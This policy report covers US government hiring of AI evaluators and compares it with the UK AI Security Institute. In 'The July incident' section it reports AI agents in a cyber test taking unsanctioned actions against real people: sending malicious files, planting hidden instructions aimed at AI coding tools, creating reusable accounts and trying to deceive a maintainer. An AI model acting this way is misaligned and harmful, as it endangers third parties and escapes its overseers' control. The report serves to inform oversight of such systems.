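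Ordinary federal hiring, in which an agency advertises a post and then rates and ranks the qualified applicants, takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. OPM gave agencies two faster ways to hire. Direct-hire authority let them skip the rating and ranking for AI posts in six occupations, including computer scientist and data scientist. Excepted service appointments, which fall outside the usual competitive rules, let them hire temporary staff for up to four years and adjust the qualifications to the work.

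Agencies used direct hire for only about 30% of their AI job announcements. Homeland Security used it to recruit an AI Corps of 50 people to work on areas ranging from air travel to cyber defence.

The government had little trouble finding applicants. Applications to its technology fellowships for AI work rose by an average of 288% in the month after Biden signed the order. By 31 March 2024, agencies and fellowship programmes had hired at least 172 people, and they expected to hire at least 72 more by the end of August. OPM (2024) counted over 250 hires after a year, so hiring went roughly to plan. But agencies outside the Defense Department still hoped to hire more than 500 people by September 2025, and reported needing over 350 in addition to those.

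The agencies reported these numbers, which covered "AI and AI-enabling" roles. These included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters as well as engineers and statisticians. A government that wants to use AI needs all of these people, but the total does not show how many could test a frontier model.

### The departures of 2025

Many of the new hires had been in their jobs for less than a year when Trump returned to office. His administration cut the workforce through mass layoffs, incentives to resign and the dismissal of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have weaker job protection. OPM does not seem to have published how many people hired in the surge left.

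The government's wider losses of technology staff are clearer. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that almost 20,000 technology employees left in 2025. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reports that, after new hires, the government was short about 16,700 IT workers by June 2026. The administration also closed 18F, a team of technologists in the General Services Administration, and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service.

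Most of those IT workers ran ordinary systems and did not assess AI risk, but two agencies that do also lost people. CISA, which does much of the work behind the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, had lost about 1,000 employees by mid-2025, roughly a third of its staff, according to press reports at the time. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed recent hires at NNSA, around 300 according to press reports and fewer than 50 according to the department. It reversed most of the dismissals within days. Even a brief dismissal can matter at an agency whose specialists need years of training and a high-level clearance, because those who return know their jobs are insecure.

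### The United States Tech Force

OPM launched the United States Tech Force in December 2025. It planned to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years, with around 100 experienced managers on loan from technology companies. Fellows earn between $150,000 and $200,000, far more than the $86,000 starting salary in Washington under the U.S. Digital Corps, an older fellowship for people at a similar career stage.

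Roughly 25 companies signed up for Tech Force at the start, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*, and there were about 40 by May 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The companies offer training, nominate employees for temporary service and agree to consider Tech Force fellows for jobs afterwards.

Kupor had hoped to have the first 1,000 recruits in place as early as March 2026. By May, agencies had made about 200 hires, but only ten people had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson promised it would reach its goal. Five hundred recruits would offset about 3% of the net loss of IT workers, and 1,000 would offset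 about 6%.

Tech Force also had plenty of candidates, drawing more than 10,000 applications, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*. OPM tests and screens applicants centrally, then offers agencies a shared list. The agencies choose, appoint and pay the people they hire. On 2 June 2026, the list of technology candidates ready to hire, from Tech Force and other programmes, held 1,829 names, according to Kupor (2026) in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*. Agency personnel offices, which were unused to hiring from a shared list, took a long time to bring people in. One official, Pete Waterman, wrote publicly that federal law's preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on leave after the post.

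Like Tech Force, the earlier Presidential Management Fellows programme had OPM pick finalists centrally and left the hiring to agencies. On average, half of the finalists in its last ten years never got a federal job, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably took other work while they waited. Tech Force has a similar weakness because Congress has not given agencies dedicated money for its fellows.

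Section 2(f) of EO 14409 required OPM to expand Tech Force's "hiring and placement pathways" for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. OPM had already opened the programme to such specialists in April. The order did not set a number of posts. The Pentagon then started its own branch of the programme, which Graham (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. OPM does not seem to have published how many cybersecurity specialists it has placed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order made much difference.

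### Other ways to get expertise

An agency that cannot recruit a specialist as an ordinary employee has several alternatives.

| Route | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The agency appoints a qualified applicant without rating and ranking | Covers only certain occupations and does not raise pay |
| Excepted service | The agency hires outside the competitive rules; Tech Force uses one form, called Schedule A | Gives no automatic route to a permanent competitive post |
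| Fixed term | A specialist serves for a set period, often two years | The specialist leaves soon after learning the job |
| Secondment from a university or non-profit | The specialist keeps the original employer, and the agency can repay the salary | Lasts four years at most and is not open to companies |
| Leave from a company | An employee takes unpaid leave and draws a federal salary | The employee must avoid matters affecting the company |
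| National laboratory | An outside operator runs the laboratory for the Energy Department and employs most of its scientists | Other agencies have to negotiate for staff time and pay for it |
| Federally funded research centre | A non-profit or university works mainly for the government under a long contract | Depends on the agency that sponsors it |
| Contractor | A company supplies people for a defined task | May also work for developers, and cannot take decisions reserved for officials |

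Secondments and laboratories have an advantage over direct hiring because another employer sets the salary. A university professor can spend two years at CAISI without taking a pay cut. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force called these secondments "excellent, but underutilized". But they bring in fewer people with recent experience training frontier models, since most of that work happens inside companies.

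The laboratories already employ cleared scientists, so they are hard to replace for nuclear and some biological tests. The research centres also have cleared staff, which is one reason for the proposal to have them assess the NSA's benchmark. Contractors can start quickly, but an agency needs enough knowledge of its own to judge their work. Kupor has complained of the government's "very heavy reliance on contractors and consultants", according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*.

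### Pay and clearances

Suppose CAISI wants to hire an engineer who designs capability tests at a developer. The ceiling on ordinary salaries under the General Schedule, the main civil service pay scale, was about $197,000 in 2026. Assume the developer pays $400,000, a figure within the ranges that leading developers have advertised for research engineers. Over a two-year term the engineer would give up:

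2 × ($400,000 − $197,000) = $406,000

That leaves out company stock, which can be worth more than the salary. An agency can ask for "critical pay", which raises the ceiling to about $250,000 and would cut the loss to $300,000. But critical pay is one of the few pay tools that need OPM's approval. Hinton (2025) reminded agencies of this in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, two days after the Tech Force launch.

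The engineer also needs a security clearance for classified tests. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a clearance takes two to six months, or longer if the applicant has complications such as foreign business ties. If ordinary hiring takes 100 days and the clearance another six months, the engineer first sees a classified test about nine months after applying. Direct hire can remove much of the hiring delay but doesn't speed up the clearance. If the engineer's two-year term begins at the start of a six-month clearance process, a quarter of the term passes before the classified work starts. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, so the models can change while an agency waits for a clearance.

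Agencies could shorten the wait with interim clearances, which let someone start after a first review raises no concerns. The Institute for Law & AI thinks agencies use them unevenly because they overestimate the chance that the final clearance will be refused. A clearance can also come through within days if the head of the agency or the White House prioritizes the case, but that works for a few people, not for hundreds at once.

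Tech Force raises pay mainly for early-career staff. It places fellows at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the scale, although some are recent graduates. One person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the experience usual at that grade. A new graduate on $150,000 is well paid by federal standards, but the pay ceiling is only about $47,000 higher, even for an expert with ten years' experience. The programme therefore does little to make pay competitive for senior evaluators, whom the government most needs for frontier testing.

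### Using AI and evaluating it

An engineer who is very good at building tools for known tasks may be a beginner at evaluating frontier models. A fellow who builds a tool to detect insurance fraud, for example, can check its results against past cases. An evaluator has to discover what a frontier model can do when nobody is sure of the answer. This involves writing new tasks, building software that lets the model act on a computer, and working out whether a failure reflects the model's limits or a poor test.

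Both programmes mostly counted people of the first kind. The talent surge's aims included AI risk policy and the safety of powerful models, but the published totals don't count evaluators separately. Tech Force lists work such as AI implementation, data modernisation and digital services. Kupor planned to have fellows at OPM work on fraud in federal employees' health insurance. The Institute for Law & AI points out that model evaluation would fit the programme's broad aims and might attract stronger applicants, because few other jobs offer that kind of national security work.

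The 250 people from the surge and the 500 from Tech Force are therefore weak evidence of whether the government can examine a new model. CAISI is so small that 20 good evaluators would change its work more than several hundred software engineers spread across other departments. Staff who use AI still help indirectly, because they make an agency better able to judge vendors' and contractors' claims.

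### What keeps specialists

Nobody seems to have published a study of why AI evaluators stay in government or leave it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 of the management and staffing requirements in EO 14110 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. But its report, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), assessed whether officials had taken steps such as setting up the task force and issuing guidance on pay. It did not track the people they hired, so it doesn't show whether they stayed.

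In 2017, GAO reviewed special pay in general and found that agencies made limited use of it and had little documented evidence of its effects, although managers believed it helped them keep staff. Higher pay probably helps, but the government has not measured how much it would take to keep an AI specialist.

Working conditions may also affect whether experts stay. In 2024, the talent task force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies. About half said they lacked the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and about half also said they had no clear way to request them. The sample was small, and the task force did not ask why people leave. Still, an evaluator who gives up $200,000 a year to do unusual work has little reason to stay if the agency cannot supply the computers needed to do it.

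The two fellowships for early-career staff differ in whether fellows are expected to stay in government. The Digital Corps was designed to lead to a permanent federal job. Its largest class so far graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but as of May the programme had not taken in a new class since Trump's return. Many Tech Force fellows are expected to move to companies when their two years end, although Kupor has said he wants talent to be "resident in government long-term".

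Short terms have some merit in a field that changes this quickly, because each new group brings fresh knowledge. They suit evaluation less well, because after six months of clearance and some months learning how an agency works, a fellow may be fully useful for only a year before the next one starts again. The Institute for Law & AI suggests letting former fellows return to permanent posts without a new competition within three years of finishing. Trump could grant that by executive order, at almost no cost.

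### Staff who come from the companies

A federal ethics law, 18 U.S.C. § 209, makes it a crime for an outside employer to pay an official for government work. Technology companies pay many employees partly in stock that becomes theirs over several years. The Office of Personnel Management found that the law was a key obstacle to borrowing these employees, because it was unclear whether they would have to give up stock they had not yet received.

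*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209*, a Justice Department opinion from March 2026, concludes that an employee on unpaid leave from a company can generally keep receiving stock awarded before government service, because the stock rewards earlier work. Under the opinion's conditions, the company should make any discretionary award before it nominates the employee, and it should offer people on government leave no better benefits than those who take leave for comparable reasons. The employee must also stay out of matters affecting the company, as section 208, a separate ethics law, requires.

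Suppose a manager receives $600,000 in company stock that vests in equal quarterly amounts over three years, and joins the government after the first year. During two years of service, the company would deliver the remaining $400,000, slightly more than the government could pay the manager over the same period at the ordinary pay ceiling. A representative of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, said the opinion "raises a lot of very serious concerns", according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). OPM replied that the opinion gave needed clarity and would help recruitment.

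The safeguards look adequate for most Tech Force work. A manager on leave from a cloud company can rebuild a benefits website and leave decisions about cloud contracts to somebody else. The Justice Department also assumed that fellows would work on separate technology projects and would not make policy.

Frontier testing fits these assumptions less easily. A Google employee on leave could not test Google's model, the one they know best. Testing an OpenAI model could pose a similar problem, because a finding that delays a rival may raise Google's stock price. The employee would also see a competitor's secrets before returning to Google. After recusing themselves from every matter that affects Google, the employee may have little frontier testing left to do.

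The opinion also gives less certainty to some of the people with the most relevant skills. It assumes a large, publicly traded company with standard pay packages and expressly excludes start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when the department wrote it. Their employees would need advice on their own circumstances, and they could commit a crime by making a mistake.

The prospect of a future job creates a conflict of interest that giving up stock would not remove. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to judge its model leniently. The ethics rules cover evaluators who are already negotiating for a job, but not those who only hope for one. The partner companies' promise to consider fellows for jobs afterwards makes the programme more attractive, but it also makes this problem slightly worse.

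Kupor replies that the benefits of industry expertise outweigh the risks. His argument is hard to dismiss for frontier models, since few people outside the developers have trained one or know where its weaknesses are likely to be. A strict ban on hiring people who have worked for developers would exclude many of the best candidates. CAISI lost a director with industry experience when the White House removed Collin Burns.

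Agencies can reasonably treat past employment differently from a continuing financial interest. Someone who has left a developer and sold its stock can be a good evaluator, provided they first spend time away from that developer's models. Someone who still receives its stock and plans to return is better suited to building tools or training other testers than to judging a particular release. Agencies could use people from universities, non-profits and the national laboratories for more of the final judgements. Those institutions sometimes take developers' money too, so agencies would still have to ask who pays for a specialist's research.

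## The UK AI Security Institute as a comparison

American agencies compete with one another for the few people who can test a frontier model, while the British government has put most of its testers in one office, the AI Security Institute. Like CAISI, the institute has no statute of its own and no power over developers.

### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million forerunner to the institute in April 2023 and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair in June. The forerunner, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, sat in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but Hogarth also reported to the prime minister. Sunak needed no new law because the staff of a unit inside a ministry are civil servants who use the minister's existing powers and spend money that Parliament has already voted for the ministry.

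Hogarth's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The taskforce therefore had senior contacts in intelligence and national security within months. In November 2023, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at his Bletchley Park summit. Leading developers agreed there to let governments test new models before release.

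Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Security Institute later called this "a clearer, more focused remit". Lutnick redirected CAISI in a similar way less than four months after the name change.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and AI adoption in the civil service. The same department therefore now promotes AI in government and houses the institute that looks for its dangers. The Institute for Government, a think tank, saw little reason to dismantle DSIT and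 noted that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and create uncertainty for staff.

### Money, staff and pay

The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, or roughly £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is unclear how many years the money has to cover, but over four years it would raise the annual budget by half.

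The institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). The model count is not comparable with CAISI's count of evaluations, because CAISI can evaluate the same model several times.

In 2025, the institute advertised technical jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000. More than half of the top figure was a special allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. The maximum is roughly $190,000, slightly less than the American ceiling of $197,000, so higher pay does not explain why the institute has more testers than CAISI. A hundred people on the top rate would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and taxes, about a quarter of the institute's budget. CAISI's whole allocation would not cover a staff of that size.

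*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. Influence is probably one attraction. The institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

The AI Security Institute's leaders have moved between government and industry. In mid-2026 it listed Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a team at OpenAI and also advised the prime minister on AI. By late November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors, and in that role they wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

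### Expertise from the rest of government

Biden's NSM-25 gave different agencies the lead on different dangers. The British government instead made one office responsible for testing and had other bodies supply specialists and knowledge. When ministers renamed the institute, they announced that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. They also set up a team on criminal misuse of AI for the institute to run jointly with the Home Office. Beaumont's appointment gave the institute's leadership knowledge of classified work, though the government has published little about any classified tests.

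This arrangement may become more complicated as the government adds new bodies. The October funding package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government has not yet explained in detail what the lab will do, so it is unclear whether the lab or the institute would take the lead if a model gave dangerous biological advice.

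OpenAI and Anthropic also offered up to £200 million in credits to use their models in the government's biosecurity work, twice what the government committed to the lab. Credits cost a developer less than their face value because it is supplying its own service. The credits could help researchers a great deal, but a lab that relies on them would have a reason to avoid antagonizing the two companies.

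### Access, and the seventeen days without it

Developers share models with the institute under voluntary agreements. DSIT reported that all the major frontier developers had signed one, and the AI Security Institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. The minister said testers had used this access to identify risks in advance, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

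He spoke four days after the US Commerce Department had restricted both models. Lutnick's letter made no public exception for an allied government's testers. In July a committee of MPs concluded that the episode showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, as MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reported.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico's reporting. An unnamed official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's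 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The effect differed between companies. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. But de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both cases fit the official's description if American agencies had already finished with Astra.

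British ministers regained access 17 days after the request became public. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The two governments do not seem to have published any terms, so the White House could presumably make the same request about the next model.

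### The simulated network attack

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it and CAISI later used for Kimi K3. Many cyber tests use short puzzles that each need one skill. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder reported that no model had done so before.

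A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

Completing a long attack depends heavily on reliability. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, then:

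chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one step)^32

A model that succeeds at 96.3% of steps would complete the attack 30% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98.4% would complete it 60% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the success rate of the whole attack. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the calculation helps explain how a model can go from rarely finishing to usually finishing within a few months.

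Ten attempts are a small sample. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. The institute also began building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Anthropic had already limited the release of Mythos Preview when the institute published its April results, so the results did not cause that decision, but they supported it and gave Anthropic's claims about the model some independent backing. The British government has since used frontier models for defence too. In October Narayan reported that two government pilots had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were trying to repair them faster.

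### The July incident

On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents that were supposed to be solving a cybersecurity challenge had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But according to *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the institute's technical paper dates the activity to 25–28 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

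The institute examined 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run, according to Scientific American. The agents sent malicious files to real people, left hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and created accounts that later agents could reuse. One tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm.

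About 8% of all runs involved such an action, and nine of those ten runs were with Mythos 5. Five of the seven models took no such action. If the institute had divided the runs equally, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have acted outside the test in roughly half of its runs.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the models' safety filters, so the agents did not escape from confinement. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that the institute urged "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident, and that neither company sold its model in the configuration tested. Ordinary customers would therefore be unlikely to see the same behaviour at the same rate. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the institute called the approach to the maintainer its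 clearest example so far of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person.

The institute declared a security incident, investigated it, and published its findings by 5 August, eight days after the discovery. It is less clear what Anthropic and OpenAI changed in response. In October, after several incidents at developers as well, Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems from rogue AI attacks. The institute's mistake was to supervise the agents too loosely for the access it had given them. An independent tester needs the same monitoring as a developer and has to pay for it from its own budget.

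### How the arrangement differs from the American one

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | One institute tests for all the main dangers | CAISI tests under its agreements, the NSA decides which models EO 14409 covers, and no public directive assigns the biological tests |
| Publication | Selected evaluations, a trends report and an account of the July incident | A few evaluations, mostly of Chinese models, and an unpublished cyber framework |
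| Technical pay | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 adverts, including an allowance | Up to about $197,000, or $250,000 with special approval |
| Classified work | Links to GCHQ and defence scientists | Much larger capacity, divided among the NSA, NNSA and the national laboratories |
| Political change | Survived a change of governing party and the break-up of its ministry | CAISI survived a change of president but has had two new names and several heads |

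The two governments differ most on publication. The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Burnham asked the British institute on 30 November to publish its letter briefing him on growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He was seeking an international agreement on AI safety and the letter helped his case, so his request doesn't prove that he would publish a finding that embarrassed him.

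In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked the institute for a meeting, then waited almost two months for a reply that offered a date when MPs would be away. Its chair complained to de Zoete in September (Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute has no statute, which would probably give it a duty to report to Parliament. It answers to ministers, who could cut its budget or move it again without a new law.

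The institute's greater stability therefore comes from political support. Governments of both main parties have wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and successive prime ministers have treated the institute as a foreign policy asset. CAISI has had no comparable backing from the White House, which had to be persuaded that frontier models were a security problem.

### Why the British model is hard to copy

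Giving CAISI more money and a direct line to the president would not reproduce all of the institute's advantages, because some of them come from Britain's limited power over frontier developers. Few of these developers are based in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government cannot stop these companies from exporting their models, and it is a much smaller customer than the Pentagon. A developer can therefore show the institute a flaw with little fear of how officials might respond. It has more reason to worry about showing one to an American agency, because the US government has used export controls against a developer.

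The same weakness leaves the institute dependent on the goodwill of the companies and Washington. Legislation could give it a right to test models before their release in Britain. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and it does not seem to have introduced one by early December. In his November statement, Burnham asked developers to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards. The only bill he named, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require essential services and some technology suppliers to report serious attacks on their systems within 24 hours, but it would leave model testing voluntary.

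A right to test would also have limits. A developer that objected could release its model later in Britain than elsewhere, and if the White House told a developer to withhold its model, the developer would have to choose between two governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and do more to support the wider testing industry. The White House cannot withhold the institute's free evaluation software, Inspect, which other national institutes and independent US evaluators already use.
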